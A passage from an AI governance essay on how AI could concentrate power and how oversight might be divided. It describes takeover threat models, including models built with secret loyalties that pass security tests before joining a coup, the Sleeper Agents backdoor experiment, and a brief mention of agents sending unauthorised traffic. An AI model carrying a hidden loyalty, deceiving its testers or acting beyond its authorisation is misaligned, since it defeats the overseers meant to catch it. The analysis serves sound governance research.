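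Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only the leader. The leaders of an AI project could build secret loyalties into their models, so that military robots would pass every security test and later take part in a coup. Or a few officials could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to develop weapons, plan strategy, persuade the public and attack computer networks until nobody could stop them.

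The danger of secret loyalties has some experimental support. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that a developer can hide a harmful response in a model, but such a response is much simpler than a concealed plan to overthrow a government.

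The rest of the argument is a forecast that depends on AI outperforming the best human experts at the skills needed to take power. No army has replaced most of its soldiers with machines. The plotters might still need people to repair the robots and supply electricity, and some of those people could refuse.

Under a system to control AI, inspectors could discover a secret loyalty before a model reached the army. But if a safety agency or national project alone had the strongest models, its senior officials would have the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about. An inspector with access to a model's weights might also be able to add a loyalty while claiming to look for one.

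### When institutions stop needing people

Authoritarian rule could also emerge without anyone plotting it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people might lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI took over their work, even if no AI system tried to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people keep institutions serving them. People have explicit influence when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, and implicit influence because institutions need them. States have relied on citizens to work, pay taxes and fight, which gave rulers reasons to educate them and extend their political rights. Even autocrats need some cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit influence may matter more than voting, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

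Suppose a government collects £800 billion of its £1,000 billion revenue from people's work and spending. A general strike that halves that £800 billion costs the government £400 billion. If AI companies later pay £900 billion of the same total, a strike that halves the remaining £100 billion costs it only £50 billion. The strikers have the same legal rights as before, but the government has much less reason to listen to them.

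Competition pushes companies and governments to hand work and decisions to AI. A company that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that lets AI decide faster, and a government that protects jobs may fear falling behind its neighbours. The companies that gain can use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, which helps them replace more workers. People might remain comfortable while losing influence, or might eventually be unable to afford land and energy because AI systems could use these more profitably. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop this.

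Their evidence is mainly about the present. They point out that consumers account for about 70% of spending in the US economy and that workers have received around 60% of its output for more than a century. These figures show how much the economy still depends on people, but the decline in that dependence is a prediction. Oil-rich states are a partial parallel, since some can pay for soldiers and public services without taxing their citizens heavily, and several are autocracies. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one, so a government that doesn't depend on its citizens' taxes need not become tyrannical.

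*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while AI still needed many human workers, those workers would keep some of their bargaining power.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, distinguishes the loss of control an individual may experience in a conversation from the permanent, structural kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It suggests that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win business while producing work that reflects human values less well, institutions could drift away from those values even while people still have jobs. This is a plausible link between the two kinds of disempowerment, but nobody has yet observed the whole sequence.

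Gradual disempowerment would also make the other routes easier. A government that could withstand a general strike would risk less by using its AI monitors against the strikers.

### Would weaker governance be safer?

The main objection to these warnings is that firms and governments can concentrate power through AI without a safety regime. None of the six systems that Sania and colleagues studied was designed to make AI safe. The American order against Fable 5 also relied on export controls, when the country's safety scheme for frontier models was voluntary. A state without an AI regulator may still have police, prosecutors and control over trade, so the fair comparison is between a safety regime and whatever would exist without it.

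Companies can accumulate power too. Neff describes how Amazon moved from selling books to providing the computing infrastructure that other businesses depend on, and how the largest cloud companies have turned early control of data into a lasting advantage. A company in that position could raise a rival's prices or refuse to serve a political movement. It has no police force, but it might lend its systems to a party that has one, in return for protection from competitors.

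*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) treats this concentration of power as a systemic risk, one that can arise without any single actor intending it. It also separates disasters from which societies could recover from permanent ones, such as a totalitarian regime that nobody could remove. The distinction matters here because temporary abuse by either a regulator or a company may be worth accepting if it prevents a permanent dictatorship run by the other.

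A safety regime could make each kind of abuse more or less likely:

| Danger | What can happen without a safety regime | How a regime could make it worse | How a regime could reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Police buy or build their own systems | Developers must identify users and keep logs | Inspectors expose secret monitoring |
| Attacks on rivals and critics | Officials use trade or security law, or a supplier cuts off a customer | Officials can suspend models or disable chips | A law requires evidence and a prompt hearing |
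| AI-enabled coup | A company builds in a secret loyalty | A few officials get exclusive access | Inspectors look for hidden loyalties |
| Gradual disempowerment | Competition pushes people out of decisions | A state relies on automated control of the public | Rules keep people in important decisions |

Suppose that weak governance leaves a 9% chance that somebody will use AI to take power unlawfully within ten years. A safety agency prevents a third of these takeovers, reducing the risk to 6%, but has a 2% chance of being captured for the same purpose. The total risk is then about 8%, so the agency makes people slightly safer. If its chance of capture is 5%, the total is about 11%, and people would be safer without it. These numbers are invented, but the comparison shows why neither the potential for abuse nor the danger of doing nothing is enough to settle whether a regime is justified.

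The objection is most convincing about surveillance, because governments already have the tools and there is good evidence that some have used them against protesters and minorities. It is less convincing about the power to stop models. The US government used export law to get two models withdrawn for less than three weeks. A worldwide system of chip licences could give officials faster and more complete power over everyone who depends on AI, but that power doesn't exist yet, so any estimate of how often officials would abuse it is a forecast.

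The added danger therefore varies greatly between safety measures. An inspector who tests a developer's models and publishes the results creates very little that a would-be autocrat could use. A record of what every user has asked, or a switch that can disable any chip, would be far more useful to him, and he would control it as soon as he took office.

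## How can oversight be kept in many hands?

A switch that can disable any chip is much less useful to an autocrat who can't operate it alone. Safeguards can divide the power to enforce a result, to see the data or to set the goals. Each has a drawback, usually delay.

### Enforcement: several keys

Suppose five people hold keys to a system that can suspend AI models, and a suspension takes effect only if three of them sign the order. Each keyholder has a 10% chance of capture by someone who wants to abuse the system, and these chances are independent. The chance that at least three are captured is

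10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

or about 0.9%, against 10% if one person held the only key. The three terms cover the cases in which exactly three, four or five keyholders are captured.

Requiring more signatures makes abuse harder, but it also makes the power harder to use when a model really is dangerous. Suppose each keyholder also has an independent 10% chance of being unreachable, or of wrongly refusing to sign, in a real emergency:

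| Signatures needed, out of five | Chance of abuse | Chance that a justified order fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

A single keyholder would have a 10% chance of each kind of failure, so the three-of-five rule makes both kinds less likely. It is probably slower, since three people have to read the evidence.

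The benefit mostly disappears if one authority appoints all five. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the minister making the appointments wants to abuse the power and chooses five loyalists. The total chance of abuse is then 10.8%, slightly higher than with one key. Even a 2% chance of such a minister would raise the total from 0.9% to 2.8%. In Hungary, one party had nominated every member of the Media Council, so requiring more of them to sign would have changed nothing.

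Keyholders are more independent if a legislature, a court and a professional body each appoint some of them, their terms end in different years, and no single official can dismiss them. They may still make the same mistake if they all rely on the same intelligence briefing.

Digital signatures can enforce a rule that several people must approve a decision. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) describes a signed record for AI agents that have halted, which is valid only with signatures from a set number of different registered people. An attacker would therefore need several people's keys. The design is meant for accountability, so it can prove who approved a decision but doesn't physically prevent anyone from going ahead. It also doesn't protect against coercion, since a ruler could get the required signatures by threatening enough keyholders.

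Building such a rule into chips is much further off. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated the readiness of 20 ways to govern AI through hardware. One was multiparty control, under which a large training run can't start until every required party has signed. Ansari rated it "speculative", the lowest rating, because nobody has built a prototype or settled who would choose the signatories, how they would protect their keys, and what would happen if one didn't respond.

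The last of these questions matters politically. Suppose four of five governments must sign. If chips run until four governments order them to stop, the rule protects the chips' owners. But if chips stop unless four governments renew their licences every month, any two governments can shut down every chip by doing nothing. Ansari expects many states to reject any system that lets one party disable chips remotely, and notes that proposals to divide this power exist only in outline.

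### Observation: checking without seeing everything

An inspector who must read everything on a company's computers to enforce a limit becomes dangerous if someone else gains control of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the less intrusive aim of showing that certain chips are not part of a large training run while revealing as little as possible about what they are doing.

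Inspectors could do much of this by accounting for compute. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁵ operations. A data centre has 10,000 chips, each capable of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so in 90 days it can do about 3.1 × 10²⁵. Its operator declares a list of jobs that are each below the limit and total 2.9 × 10²⁵. If the list is accurate, the centre had only 0.2 × 10²⁵ operations to spare, a fifth of what a banned run would need. The inspectors don't have to know what any of the jobs were for. But five centres with the same gap could hide a banned run between them, so somebody has to add up the gaps across centres.

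The inspectors also have to check that the list is accurate. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting a device on every cable that connects the data centre to the outside world. The device computes hashes of all the traffic, short codes that change if the data change and can't feasibly be turned back into the data. The auditor receives only the hashes and later picks some at random. The operator then has to send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks the data without showing them to the auditor.

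If the operator has misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰) of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there is. An optical splitter copies everything on the auditor's line, so the operator can check that the auditor gets only hashes. Neither side has to trust a chip that the other might have tampered with.

Cankaya and colleagues have published a specification for the device but no test of a working one. They estimate that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. The design depends on guards or sensors to ensure that no other cable or radio signal leaves the building. The device is meant to catch the results of a secret job as they are sent out, not the job itself, and it can't find a hidden data centre.

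It also creates a privacy risk. The operator has to keep the full contents of the traffic, including customers' conversations with the model, for as long as the agreement requires. The auditor never reads them, but the police could demand them. Requiring auditors to choose their samples within, say, 30 days would let the operator delete the rest.

Zero-knowledge proofs could reveal even less, because they let a checker confirm that a claim is true without seeing the data behind it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that a particular model produced an output, that every training step used the declared data, or that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. However, such proofs cover only the work that a developer declares, so they don't rule out an undeclared training run elsewhere.

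#### How mature are the methods?

Ansari's ratings suggest that the methods ready for use are mostly the older and cruder ones:

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspection |
| Needs engineering | Chip registries, location checks that time a signal |
| Needs research | Counting operations on the chip, proof of training, off-switches in hardware |
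| Speculative | Training runs that need several parties' signatures |

A mechanism for counting operations on the chip would probably take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. Ansari argues that hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof, provided that inspectors can detect tampering. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), another survey of these methods, covers only their technical feasibility, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which may be harder to solve.

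Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think states could eventually combine six largely independent layers of verification. Three use technology: security features in chips, taps on the connections between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Cheats could probably get round the technical layers until much more research is done. Whistleblower programmes could start sooner, but they work only if somebody who knows about a violation is willing to report it.

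Baker and colleagues warn that verification can itself centralise information and power. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a design that carries this risk. A sealed case holds an AI chip and a second processor, which checks how the chip is used. The second processor could also stop the chip from breaking a set of rules, so whoever can update its software can turn a tool for inspecting the chip into one for blocking its use. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement through such devices. The same rule should probably cover software updates.

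### Goal setting: who writes the rules?

Outsiders can help map a control system even when they have no formal power over it. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) tested this in a Dutch city that publishes a register of its algorithms. They chose Avola, software that applies written rules to help caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits.

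The eight participants were four municipal staff, two people from the municipal ombudsman's office and two from civil society organisations. The researchers interviewed the municipal staff and held a workshop with the other four. Six of the eight then joined mapping workshops, where each marked what was missing or unclear on a printed map of Avola based mainly on the register. The researchers merged the six maps and used the result in a hazard analysis with STPA, the method other researchers have applied to AI developers.

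Each group noticed different things. Municipal staff added the politicians who commission and approve the software. Civil society staff added ways to complain outside the municipality, such as through the data protection authority and the courts. The ombudsman's staff pointed out that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was the only human contact on the map.

The register recorded that officials had assessed Avola's effect on fundamental rights, but did not include their findings. The assessment, which the researchers obtained, described errors as so marginal that "no number can be attached" to them. A claimant who suspected a pattern of mistakes would therefore struggle to prove it. The final analysis included the inability to contest a decision as a loss in its own right, whereas the analyses of AI developers by Mylius and by Carlucci and colleagues had listed only losses to the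 company.

The study is encouraging evidence that a more varied group draws a better map, but it was small, had no comparison group and included no welfare claimants. Participants worked mainly on the map and the researchers did the rest of the analysis, so outsiders didn't directly choose which losses to count. The exercise didn't oblige the city to change Avola. Participation also takes staff time, and the municipality had lacked the capacity to involve the public in its own assessment.

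#### Can the public set rules for AI?

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic trained one small model on the principles with broad support and another on principles its staff had written. The two did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics.

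The experiment showed that a company can train a usable model on rules drafted by the public, but it didn't bind Anthropic. The company's staff decided how to combine and word the statements, and Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to its rules for Claude 3. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people in several countries about how its models should behave. It changed some of its published rules in response and declined to change others. In September 2026, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount, Microsoft opened a draft code of conduct for its models to six weeks of public comment. In all three cases the company kept the final decision.

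Citizens' assemblies give a smaller group more time to consider an issue. Organisers choose members by lottery, then let them question experts and discuss the issue before making recommendations. Belgium brought together 60 people for three weekends in 2024 to discuss AI, but politicians were free to ignore their recommendations. In the same year, Taiwan's digital ministry texted 200,000 people and convened 447 of them online to discuss fraudulent online advertising, including deepfakes of celebrities. Most wanted platforms to verify advertisers and accept some liability. The assembly's vote was not binding, but parliament passed a law imposing similar duties a few months later.

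An assembly's proposal can also go to a referendum. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended replacing the constitution's near-total ban on abortion, and voters approved the change in 2018. A similar procedure could settle a few broad questions about limits on AI, such as whether the police may search chatbot records, but it would be too slow for technical rules that need frequent updates.

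A non-binding public exercise can still change minds, but its participants have little more power than the Chilean viewers with Beer's dial. A government or company could give them more by promising in advance to adopt their proposals or publish its reasons for refusing. Whoever chooses the question would still have a lot of influence. If a company asks only how polite its chatbot should be, participants don't get to discuss whether the company should keep their conversations. Majorities can also choose rules that harm minorities, which is one reason to let courts overturn those rules.

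### Appeals, courts and expiry dates

In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined personal records to predict welfare fraud. The judges ruled that the law behind it violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders couldn't check how the system worked. This is good evidence that a court can end an official surveillance scheme. But the ruling came about two years after campaigners filed the case, and a small AI company under suspension could go bankrupt much sooner than that.

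Courts provide weaker oversight when only one side appears. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears most government applications in secret, had approved nearly 34,000 and rejected 11 by the end of 2012. The court's defenders reply that officials withdraw or rewrite weak applications before a ruling. Even so, a judge who hears only from the government is poorly placed to discover what it has left out.

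A useful appeal against an AI regulator would therefore need a quick hearing, access to the evidence, and someone to argue the other side. The regulator should have to justify a suspension, because the developer may not know what it is supposed to disprove. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want decisions not to act recorded and reviewed. Otherwise a regulator could protect a favoured company by doing nothing, and there would be no order to appeal against.

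Expiry dates make officials ask again for a power they already hold. Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 an expiry date, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. One of the other two, which the government had used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, was due to expire in 2015. By then Edward Snowden had revealed the programme, and Congress ended the bulk collection. An expiry date is therefore more valuable if legislators know how officials have used the power, because otherwise they may renew it out of habit.

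### Would the leaders of a central project face limits?

If a government merged frontier AI development into one project, most of these safeguards would have to work inside it. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven measures for an American project. They are mainly meant to prevent accidents and misuse, so some of them do little to restrain the people in charge:

| Measure | What it adds | Does it limit the leaders? |
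|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Reports of dangerous abilities, a dissent channel and protection for whistleblowers | Partly, because staff can take a dispute to a panel |
| Pause protocols | Any technical staff member can halt training | Yes, for a short time |
| Board oversight | Experts must approve training and internal use | Yes, on technical safety |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks procedures and another estimates the risk | Partly, because they can expose a problem but not stop it |
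| Geopolitics division | Intelligence on rivals and plans for crises | Hardly |
| Verification project | Tools for checking compliance with treaties | Only if there is a treaty |
| Automated research plan | Limits on how much authority AI systems can have | Partly, because the board must approve the plan |

The board is the most powerful of these checks. Congress would give it legal authority, and a model would need a supermajority of its votes to pass each major checkpoint. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests appointing its members the way two American nuclear safety bodies appoint theirs. Each body has five seats, which the President fills with the Senate's consent, and no more than three members may belong to one party. If a supermajority meant four votes out of five, one party's members couldn't approve a dangerous model by themselves.

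That protection is weaker if the President can dismiss members who disagree. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, without giving a cause. Hastings-Woodhouse considers the commission the closest parallel to the proposed board.

The board's remit also leaves a large gap, because the board would judge whether a model was technically safe but not how the government used it. It could block a model that might escape human control, but would have no say if the President wanted to use an obedient one against political opponents. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the remit partly to avoid giving the board too much power, and leaves the wider risk of concentrated power outside the scope of the proposals. The crisis plans cover an attempted coup by people inside the project, and mention emergency shutdowns and military intervention, but they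 don't specify who would act if the President were one of the plotters.

Limiting the leaders would take other measures, such as requiring an outside body to approve certain uses of the model and letting inspectors read a log of the leaders' own instructions. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend giving several independent bodies access to powerful AI capabilities, so that no small group has exclusive access. This would make theft or misuse by one of those bodies more likely, a risk that a central project is supposed to reduce.

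### Can many vetoes work quickly enough?

Dividing power over a system can leave nobody able to control it. Nabben, Wang and Zargham (2024), in *Decentralised Governance for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, studied a prototype meditation cabin that uses a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, to take payments and unlock its own door. They warn that blockchain projects can be hard to monitor and correct without a central authority. Overseers can take time to agree on how to correct a cabin, but they would need to act quickly to stop an AI agent that is breaking into other people's computers.

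One compromise is to make a temporary stop easy to order and hard to extend. In Hastings-Woodhouse's version, any member of the technical staff can halt a training run through one designated colleague. They might then have an hour to justify the halt to the compliance and risk teams. If the threat seems credible, the case goes to the board and a senior official within several more hours. Toyota's factories similarly let any worker on the production line stop it.

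If five people can each order a three-day stop alone, and each does so by mistake once every ten years, the project will lose an average of a day and a half a year. That does little harm to a training run, which can resume from a saved copy. It does much more harm when an ambulance service relies on the model, so a stop there should probably need a second signature or a backup system.

The compromise would also make some abuses harder. An order like the one against Fable 5, which lasted more than two weeks, would lapse after three days unless officials persuaded an independent body to extend it.

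But an official could issue a new three-day order whenever the old one expired. To prevent this, the rule would have to require new evidence or a different person's approval for a second stop. Even one stop could do serious damage if it took away a tool that journalists were using in the last three days before an election, because a court couldn't easily rerun the campaign even if it later punished the official.

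A short limit can also expire before anyone understands the danger. OpenAI, for example, took about two months to understand what its agents' unauthorised traffic meant. The body that grants extensions should therefore be able to grant a limited one while the evidence is still unresolved. One person might be able to stop a model for three days, three of five keyholders for 30 days, and only a court or legislature for longer.

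Oversight rules must also cover what happens when the overseers are divided. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let an emergency stop lapse unless an independent body extended it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests requiring a supermajority to resume training after a pause. If resuming required four votes on a board of five and only three members voted for it, Hastings-Woodhouse's rule would keep the project stopped, while Rosenbacke and colleagues' rule would let it continue when the stop lapsed.

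The two rules suit different decisions. When officials suspend a service that people already use, the suspension should end unless others agree to extend it, because users lose the service in the meantime and the order may be an abuse of power. Several independent people should have to agree before a project begins something irreversible, such as giving a new model control of weapons.
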